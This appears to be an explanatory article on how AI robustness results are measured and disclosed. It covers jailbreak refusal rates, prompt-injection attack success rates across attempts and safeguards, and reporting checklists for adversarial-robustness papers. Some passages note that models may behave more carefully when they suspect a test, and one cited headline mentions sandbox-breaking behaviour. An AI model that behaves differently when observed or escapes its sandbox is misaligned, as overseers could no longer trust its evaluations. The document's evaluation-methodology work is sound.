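In the coding test, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests and Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6%. Each model ran ten times on each of 61 prompts, giving 610 results per model. Repeated runs of one prompt are not independent, so the margin of error depends largely on the number of prompts. For a rate near 90%, it could be as large as seven or eight points.

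In the computer-use test, the rates for Opus and Sonnet models average runs with and without reasoning (a mode in which the model works through a problem before it answers), while the rates for Mythos models in the same table cover only runs with reasoning. Prompt injection results suggest that the reasoning setting matters little for some models. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic card, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in computer-use tasks succeeded 17.8% of the time with extended reasoning and 20.0% with standard reasoning. For Mythos Preview, the rates were 0.43% and 0.39%.

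The type of task, the number of attempts and the safeguards matter far more. VentureBeat summarises the figures for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Environment | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Computer use, with extended reasoning | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Computer use, with extended reasoning | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Computer use, with extended reasoning | 200 | On | 57.1% |

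A headline could truthfully put the success rate for this one model at 0% or at 78.6%.

Safeguards can also change which model answers. When Fable's classifiers block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model responds instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers of an earlier version could not readily tell which model they were testing. The problem resembles undocumented resizing in hosted image models, but here the provider replaces the whole model. Blocks also become more or less frequent between releases. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, so a test of the public product would measure Fable itself more often with 5.2.

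Language models, unlike image classifiers, may react to being tested. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and said this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. A low attack success rate could partly reflect a model behaving more carefully when it suspects a test, which a configuration file would not show.

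### Figures from two developers

OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the gain to new training techniques. Anthropic's card gives Mythos 5.1 a refusal rate of 90.3% for malicious coding requests. The 1.2-point difference does not show which model is safer, because the tests differ. OpenAI's set consists of jailbreaks, whereas Anthropic's consists of malicious requests, such as help with writing malware, given to a coding agent with a particular system prompt. Each company also chose its own prompts and its own rules for judging the answers.

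OpenAI's comparison of its two models is more informative, if it ran the same test on both under the same conditions. Part of the gain could still come from training on prompts that resemble the test. OpenAI also says more broadly that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. This claim depends less on one set of prompts because it is based on internal and external testing as well as offline tests.

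Scores on the same test can measure different things. On its evaluations hub, OpenAI defines its score for StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test, as the model's safety against the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. If 3 of 30 techniques break a model on a given prompt, the same answers give an average attack success rate of 10%, an OpenAI safety score of 0, and a success rate of 100% for an attacker who may try all 30 techniques.

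Results in a developer's own model card are not always comparable. Anthropic notes that its figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies or from public leaderboards, although it sometimes ran the tests itself. It also warns that results for its older models can differ from those in earlier cards because it has updated the tests. It is therefore safer to compare models within one table of one card, after checking the notes, than to compare two cards from the same company.

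Comparisons between developers are sounder when one evaluator runs the same attacks on every model. In the Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 100 attempts was 63% for Claude Opus 4.5 and as high as 92% for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Because the models faced the same attacks and attempt limits, this gap is much better evidence than the refusal rates from OpenAI and Anthropic. The test still compared complete configurations, so differences in reasoning mode, system prompt and safeguards could explain part of the gap.

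## What a paper should report

Researchers have published several sets of rules on what a robustness paper should disclose, but none covers everything, and audits show that many papers omit even basic settings.

### What the existing rules require

The table compares four sets of rules. Three concern image classifiers, and the last concerns language models.

| Rules | Threat model and attack | Pre-processing | Training | Main omissions |
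|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans report (2018) | Attack, its settings and the library version | "Sufficient information" about it | Model family | Adversary's knowledge, scale of ε, training settings |
| Checklist by Carlini and colleagues (2019) | Adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and every attack setting | The attack must cover the whole defence | Code and trained model | Scale of ε, clipping range, training settings, repeated training runs |
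| RobustBench | Fixed norm, ε and attack | Any, as part of the model | Public paper, trained model, flag for extra data | Training settings, repeated training runs |
| Beyer and colleagues (2026) | Attack budget, number of attempts, judge | Chat template, tokeniser, numerical precision | Separate prompts for training and testing | Training settings |

The CleverHans report is the only one of the three image documents that directly asks users to describe their data pre-processing. The first part of the library's version number goes up whenever a bug fix changes any benchmark result, and Papernot and colleagues advise comparing only results that share that first part. This is useful because, as Pintor and colleagues found, an attack's implementation can determine whether it succeeds.

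Carlini and colleagues wrote their checklist to catch weak attacks. Several of its tests would also expose a scale error, such as attacking a similar model without the defence and raising the budget until accuracy falls to random guessing. They also ask researchers to justify the perturbation budget. But the checklist has no item on whether ε applies to pixels or standardised values, and a reader would find the weight decay only in a released training script.

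RobustBench replaces much of the disclosure with a common test. Croce and colleagues evaluate each model themselves and require a public paper and a copy of the trained weights, which submitters may share privately. They accept an entry without weights only temporarily and label it "unverified". They publish a collection of models that users load through one interface, which removes differences such as custom input normalisation. In 2021, the collection held 39 of the 63 models on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Image resolution counts as part of the model. The footnotes mention some training goals, such as using little compute, but the entry rules don't require submitters to report training settings.

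Beyer and colleagues add conditions that matter only for language models. They recommend using at least two judges, checking about 100 answers by hand, and testing how often a defence refuses harmless requests. They also want conferences to make such rules mandatory and specific to each subfield, because researchers tend to ignore general advice that doesn't fit their work.

Some conferences also have committees that check the code and data behind accepted papers and award badges from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The badges certify that the material is available, that it runs, or that it reproduces the results. Participation is voluntary, and no badge certifies that the test itself was sound.

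### What papers disclose in practice

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, examined 744 machine learning papers published at four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. The papers cover machine learning in security generally, not just adversarial robustness.

| What the audit looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Full description of the model's hyperparameters | 312 of 744 papers (42%) |
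| Full description of training | 410 of 744 papers (55%) |
| Released code | 298 of 744 papers (40%) |
| Trained model included with the code | 17% of the 298 |
| Code that reproduced the claimed results | 59 of the 298 (20%) |

The team could reproduce the results of only about 8% of all 744 papers. The true share is probably higher, because the team spent at most an hour getting each project to run and stopped training after ten hours. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published one. For a robust accuracy of 53%, that margin is 2.7 points in either direction, larger than the gap between many competing methods.

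A follow-up study, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), found similar results at four smaller conferences. It found code or data for 36% of 324 machine learning papers, and 39% of those releases ran.

*Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviews 30 software engineering papers on testing neural networks. Of the 14 that trained their own models, 12 either did not tune the hyperparameters or did not say whether they had. Twenty-two papers tested only models without a defence, which are easy to improve. Nine papers retrained a network on newly generated inputs, and seven of these did not check whether more training on the old data would have helped as much.

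The share of AI papers with both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which analysed 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. It cites an earlier study that reproduced 86% of papers with code and data but only 33% of papers with data alone. Code probably accounts for much of that gap, though careful researchers may also be more likely to release it.

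Coding agents now make reproduction much easier. In a 19-day event in 2026, 1,221 participants used them to check 2,226 papers from ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that an automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 of them (12%). The judge found a false or disputed claim in 23%, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. These figures are rough because many tests were small. Hugging Face's (2026) rules for the event gave a "toy-scale" reproduction half the points of a full one. A test that small can confirm that a defence fails, but not that one method beats another by two percentage points.

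Reproducing a figure does not show that it is correct. If the released code applies ε to standardised values, everyone who runs it will get the same inflated robust accuracy.

### A minimum record

The table lists the conditions that a paper on image classifiers should disclose. "Up" means that not disclosing the condition can make a model look more robust than it is, and "down" means that it can make the model look less robust. The last column shows whether a reader could determine the condition from the released code and weights.

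| Condition | Direction | Size of the effect | What to disclose | Do code and weights settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's goal and knowledge | Up | 75% fell to 3% under a longer attack that took the defence into account | Targeted or untargeted; access to weights, scores or labels; knowledge of the defence | No |
| Norm and ε | Either | 51.0% for L∞ at 8/255 and 4.7% for L1 at 12, on one model | The norm, and ε as an exact fraction | Yes |
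| Reason for the chosen ε | Down | 73.7% rose to 79.5% without invalid altered images | Why changes within ε should not alter the correct answer | No |
| Scale of ε | Up; down if the attack clips to the wrong range | 0.2% in pixel space, 40.1% after standardisation | Pixel or model input space, mean and standard deviation, clipping range, step size | Yes |
| Resizing and cropping | Up | An attack that ignored resizing needed changes 4.5 times larger | Image size before and after, resizing routine, library version | Partly, if the code fixes the library versions |
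| Rounding, compression, purification | Up | 70.6% fell to 42.8% with exact gradients | Every step in order, how the attack computes gradients, number of random draws | Yes |
| Attack | Up | 53.6% under ten-step PGD, 48.5% under AutoAttack | Attack, library version, loss, steps, step size, restarts | Yes |
| Images counted | Up | 50% becomes 62.5% without the images that an 80%-accurate model already gets wrong | Number of images, how the researchers chose them, denominator | Yes |
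| Training settings | Either | 46.4% to 52.2% from weight decay alone | Architecture, optimiser, learning-rate schedule, weight decay, batch size, epochs, training attack | Yes, with the training code |
| Training data | Up | 53.3% rose to 59.8% with 500,000 extra images | Number and source of all images, including synthetic ones | Partly |
| Choice of checkpoint | Up | 48.6% at the end of training, 56.8% at the best point | The rule, and the images and attack behind it | Partly |
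| Variation between training runs | Either | Standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.54 points | Number of runs, mean and standard deviation | No |
| Tuning effort | Up for the better-tuned method | About 4% rose to 44% after one change to a recipe | Number of settings tried for each method, and on which images | No |

If code and weights are available, readers can settle most questions about measurement by running new attacks themselves. They can settle fewer questions about training, because they can't tell from the weights how many other versions the researchers trained and discarded, or whether the researchers used test images to choose between them. The text also has to justify the choice of ε, because that choice is a judgement about the application.

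Papers need to report the variation between training runs, which is what matters for comparing training methods. Repeating only the attack greatly understates this variation, because AutoAttack's results barely change between runs. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models, the standard deviation was at most 0.018 points.

Tests of language models need some additional items:

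| Condition | Size of the effect on attack success rate | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and chat template | 77% with a system prompt, 47% without | Full text of the prompt, source of the template |
| Numerical precision | 77% at 16 bits, 71% at 8 bits | Bits per weight and compression method |
| Number of attempts | 4.7% after one attempt, 63% after 100 | Attempts per request, sampling settings, how the researchers combined the results |
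| Judge | 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge | Judge, threshold for harm, error rates on a sample checked by hand |

Outsiders can't inspect the weights of most commercial models, so published documents such as system cards are often the only evidence of the training setup, pre-processing and threat model.

### Using the record to compare two papers

Suppose paper A introduces a new training method and reports 54.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Paper B, from another group, reports 57.4% for a different method on the same architecture. Both papers and all their figures are invented. The table fills in the record for A and adds what B discloses.

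| Condition | Paper A | Paper B | Possible effect on B's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85.6% | 85.1% | – |
| Robust accuracy | 54.9% | 57.4% | – |
| Adversary | Untargeted, white-box, knows the defence | Same | None |
| Norm and ε | L∞, 8/255 | L∞, 0.031 | About 0.3 points too high |
| Reason for ε | Standard budget, for comparison with other work | Not stated | None |
| Scale of ε | Pixel values from 0 to 1; the model standardises with means 0.491, 0.482, 0.447 and standard deviations 0.247, 0.243, 0.262 | "We normalise the inputs", with the same values | About 24 points too high if the attack changed normalised values |
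| Other pre-processing | None | None | None |
| Attack | AutoAttack, standard version | PGD, 20 steps, one start | About 5 points too high |
| Images counted | All 10,000 test images | 1,000 test images, selection not stated | About 3 points either way |
| Training settings | WRN-34-10, SGD, 110 epochs, batch size 128, learning rate 0.1 cut tenfold at epochs 100 and 105, weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴, ten-step PGD at 8/255 | WRN-34-10, ten-step PGD; weight decay not stated | Several points, as a real difference between the models |
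| Training data | 49,000 CIFAR-10 images, no synthetic images | "No extra data" | Several points if B used synthetic images, also a real difference |
| Checkpoint | Best under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out training images | "Early stopping" | A few tenths if B used test images |
| Training runs | Three, standard deviation 0.2 | One | About 0.6 points either way |
| Tuning effort | Four settings of the new method and four of the baseline, on the held-out images | Baseline figures copied from older papers | None on the figure, but B's claimed gain may be too large |

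B's figure is 2.5 points higher, but the weaker attack could explain the whole difference, so B's paper doesn't show that its model is more robust than A's. If the attack and the rounded ε inflated the figure by the usual amounts, B's model would score about 52% under A's conditions.

The doubt about the scale of ε is more serious. B's clean accuracy is typical of a model trained against pixel changes of 8/255, and lower than would be normal for one trained against changes of 2/255. B also reports that the same attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0.0%. This is only weak evidence that the attack worked on pixels, because the undefended networks in the study by Valentim and colleagues kept just 1% to 7% accuracy under L∞ attacks on standardised inputs.

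Suppose B's weights are public but its code is not. The best re-run is then AutoAttack on B's model, with all 10,000 test images, a budget of 8/255 in pixel space and the normalisation inside the model. The reader should first check that the model reaches 85.1% clean accuracy. If it doesn't, the normalisation or another part of the set-up is probably wrong, and any result under attack would be meaningless.

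The re-run would settle most of the doubts about measurement. A's model scores 54.9%, so it is more robust than B's if B's scores about 52%, and less robust if B's scores 56.5%. If the two scores are within about 0.6 points of each other, the methods are level, given the variation between training runs.

Even a score of 56.5% would not show that B's training method is better, because B may have used a larger weight decay or synthetic images. Testing the method requires training a model with it on A's data and with A's other settings, preferably several times. B's authors should also have the chance to tune their method for those settings, since settings that suit one method may not suit another.

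Retraining a model once takes only a little more than twice as much computation as testing it with AutoAttack. In the tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack took about 5,100 forward and backward passes per image, or about 51 million for the full test set. Training with ten-step PGD takes 22 passes per image in each epoch, or about 120 million over 110 epochs. But a fair comparison needs several retraining runs, each followed by a test.

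### Do reporting rules change anything?

Carlini and colleagues warn researchers against following a checklist without thinking, and describe the items on their own checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient. They expect that some useless defences would satisfy every item, while some of the strongest, including adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues proposed it, do not.

The evidence on whether formal rules work is mixed. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, documentation began to improve before conferences introduced reproducibility checklists. The 2023 audit found no statistically significant rise in released code after security conferences began to evaluate it (p = 0.068), but it had only three years of data from after that change.

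The 2025 audit compared two conferences that introduced evaluation committees in 2017. At ACSAC, code that the committee had evaluated was between 7 and 54 percentage points more likely to run than other code. At WiSec, the audit found no clear difference. ACSAC may have done better because its evaluators work with the researchers for a month to fix problems, but researchers with working code may also be more willing to submit it. Badges can be unreliable. Of the 22 releases certified as reproducing their results, 24% did not run for the auditors, and one paper with all three badges had published only supplementary figures.

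These results suggest that rules help most when someone checks the answers. Recorded values are easier to check than ticked boxes. A reviewer can't check "We used a strong attack", but can spot a weak attack and a clipping error in "PGD, 20 steps, one start, values clipped to 0–1 after standardisation", even if the researchers noticed neither.

### The cost of re-running baselines

Fair comparisons are expensive, especially for small laboratories. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small test sets speed up research and that 50 requests were enough to show that one type of attack almost always succeeds.

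However, if each paper tests a different subset of prompts, the next team has to rerun every older method on its own subset. Beyer and colleagues suggest that every new data set include a small fixed subset for quick experiments, with the full set reserved for the main claims. They acknowledge the risk that reviewers will start to accept results from the small subset.

Releasing weights saves more time than any other single step, because nobody has to retrain the model to test it. When Athalye and colleagues examined defences from ICLR 2018, they spent five times as long re-implementing them as attacking them. With the weights available, AutoAttack took between 1.6 and 15.1 hours on one graphics card for the four models that Croce and colleagues timed. Sometimes no re-run is necessary. If a later attack has already reduced an older defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, Carlini and colleagues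 say that new papers should quote the 80%.

### A standard test or full disclosure

With a standard test, readers don't have to convert between budgets or attacks. But if everyone uses the same attack, researchers may, even unintentionally, develop defences that stop that attack and little else.

Croce and colleagues found an example on their own leaderboard, a defence with an irregular activation function and a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, reduced it further to 7.40%. In response, they added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. They also invite others to submit stronger attacks, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

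RobustBench, the standard test, excludes models that give no useful gradient, make random choices or run an optimisation loop for each input, because no standard attack tests them reliably. This rules out diffusion purifiers. Croce and colleagues admit that the exclusions could discourage research on such defences, but they consider an unreliable ranking worse. For excluded defences, a reader has to rely on a full description of the system and of an adaptive attack on it.

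Flawed evaluations are a more serious problem in robustness research than in areas such as image generation, which improved quickly while researchers criticised its main measure of quality. Beyer and colleagues raise the possibility that the flaws matter little in robustness research too, since machine learning has often advanced despite flawed metrics. But researchers usually keep changing a defence until their attack fails, and it is often easier to disable a weak attack than to make the model robust. A weak attack therefore steers them towards the wrong defences as well as adding noise.

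A standard test works well for the budget, scale and attack, where most researchers want the same settings, but a compulsory training recipe would favour the methods it suits. It is sensible to combine a standard test for every model that qualifies with an adaptive attack for every new defence and full disclosure of training.

### Pipelines kept private for security

Sitawarin and colleagues showed that an attacker can usually identify a fixed resizing step with a few dozen queries. Keeping such a step secret therefore gives little protection, though a company may argue that publishing its pre-processing or system prompt would help attackers. A robustness figure that depends on the secret will probably be too high for an attacker who finds it.

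Companies can have good reasons for not releasing weights, such as commercial value or the risk of misuse. They can still publish the threat model, the attack settings, the number of attempts and how they judged success. They can also let an outside evaluator test the model privately, much as researchers can share weights with RobustBench without publishing them. If a company does neither, its figure should be labelled "unverified", as RobustBench does for entries without weights.
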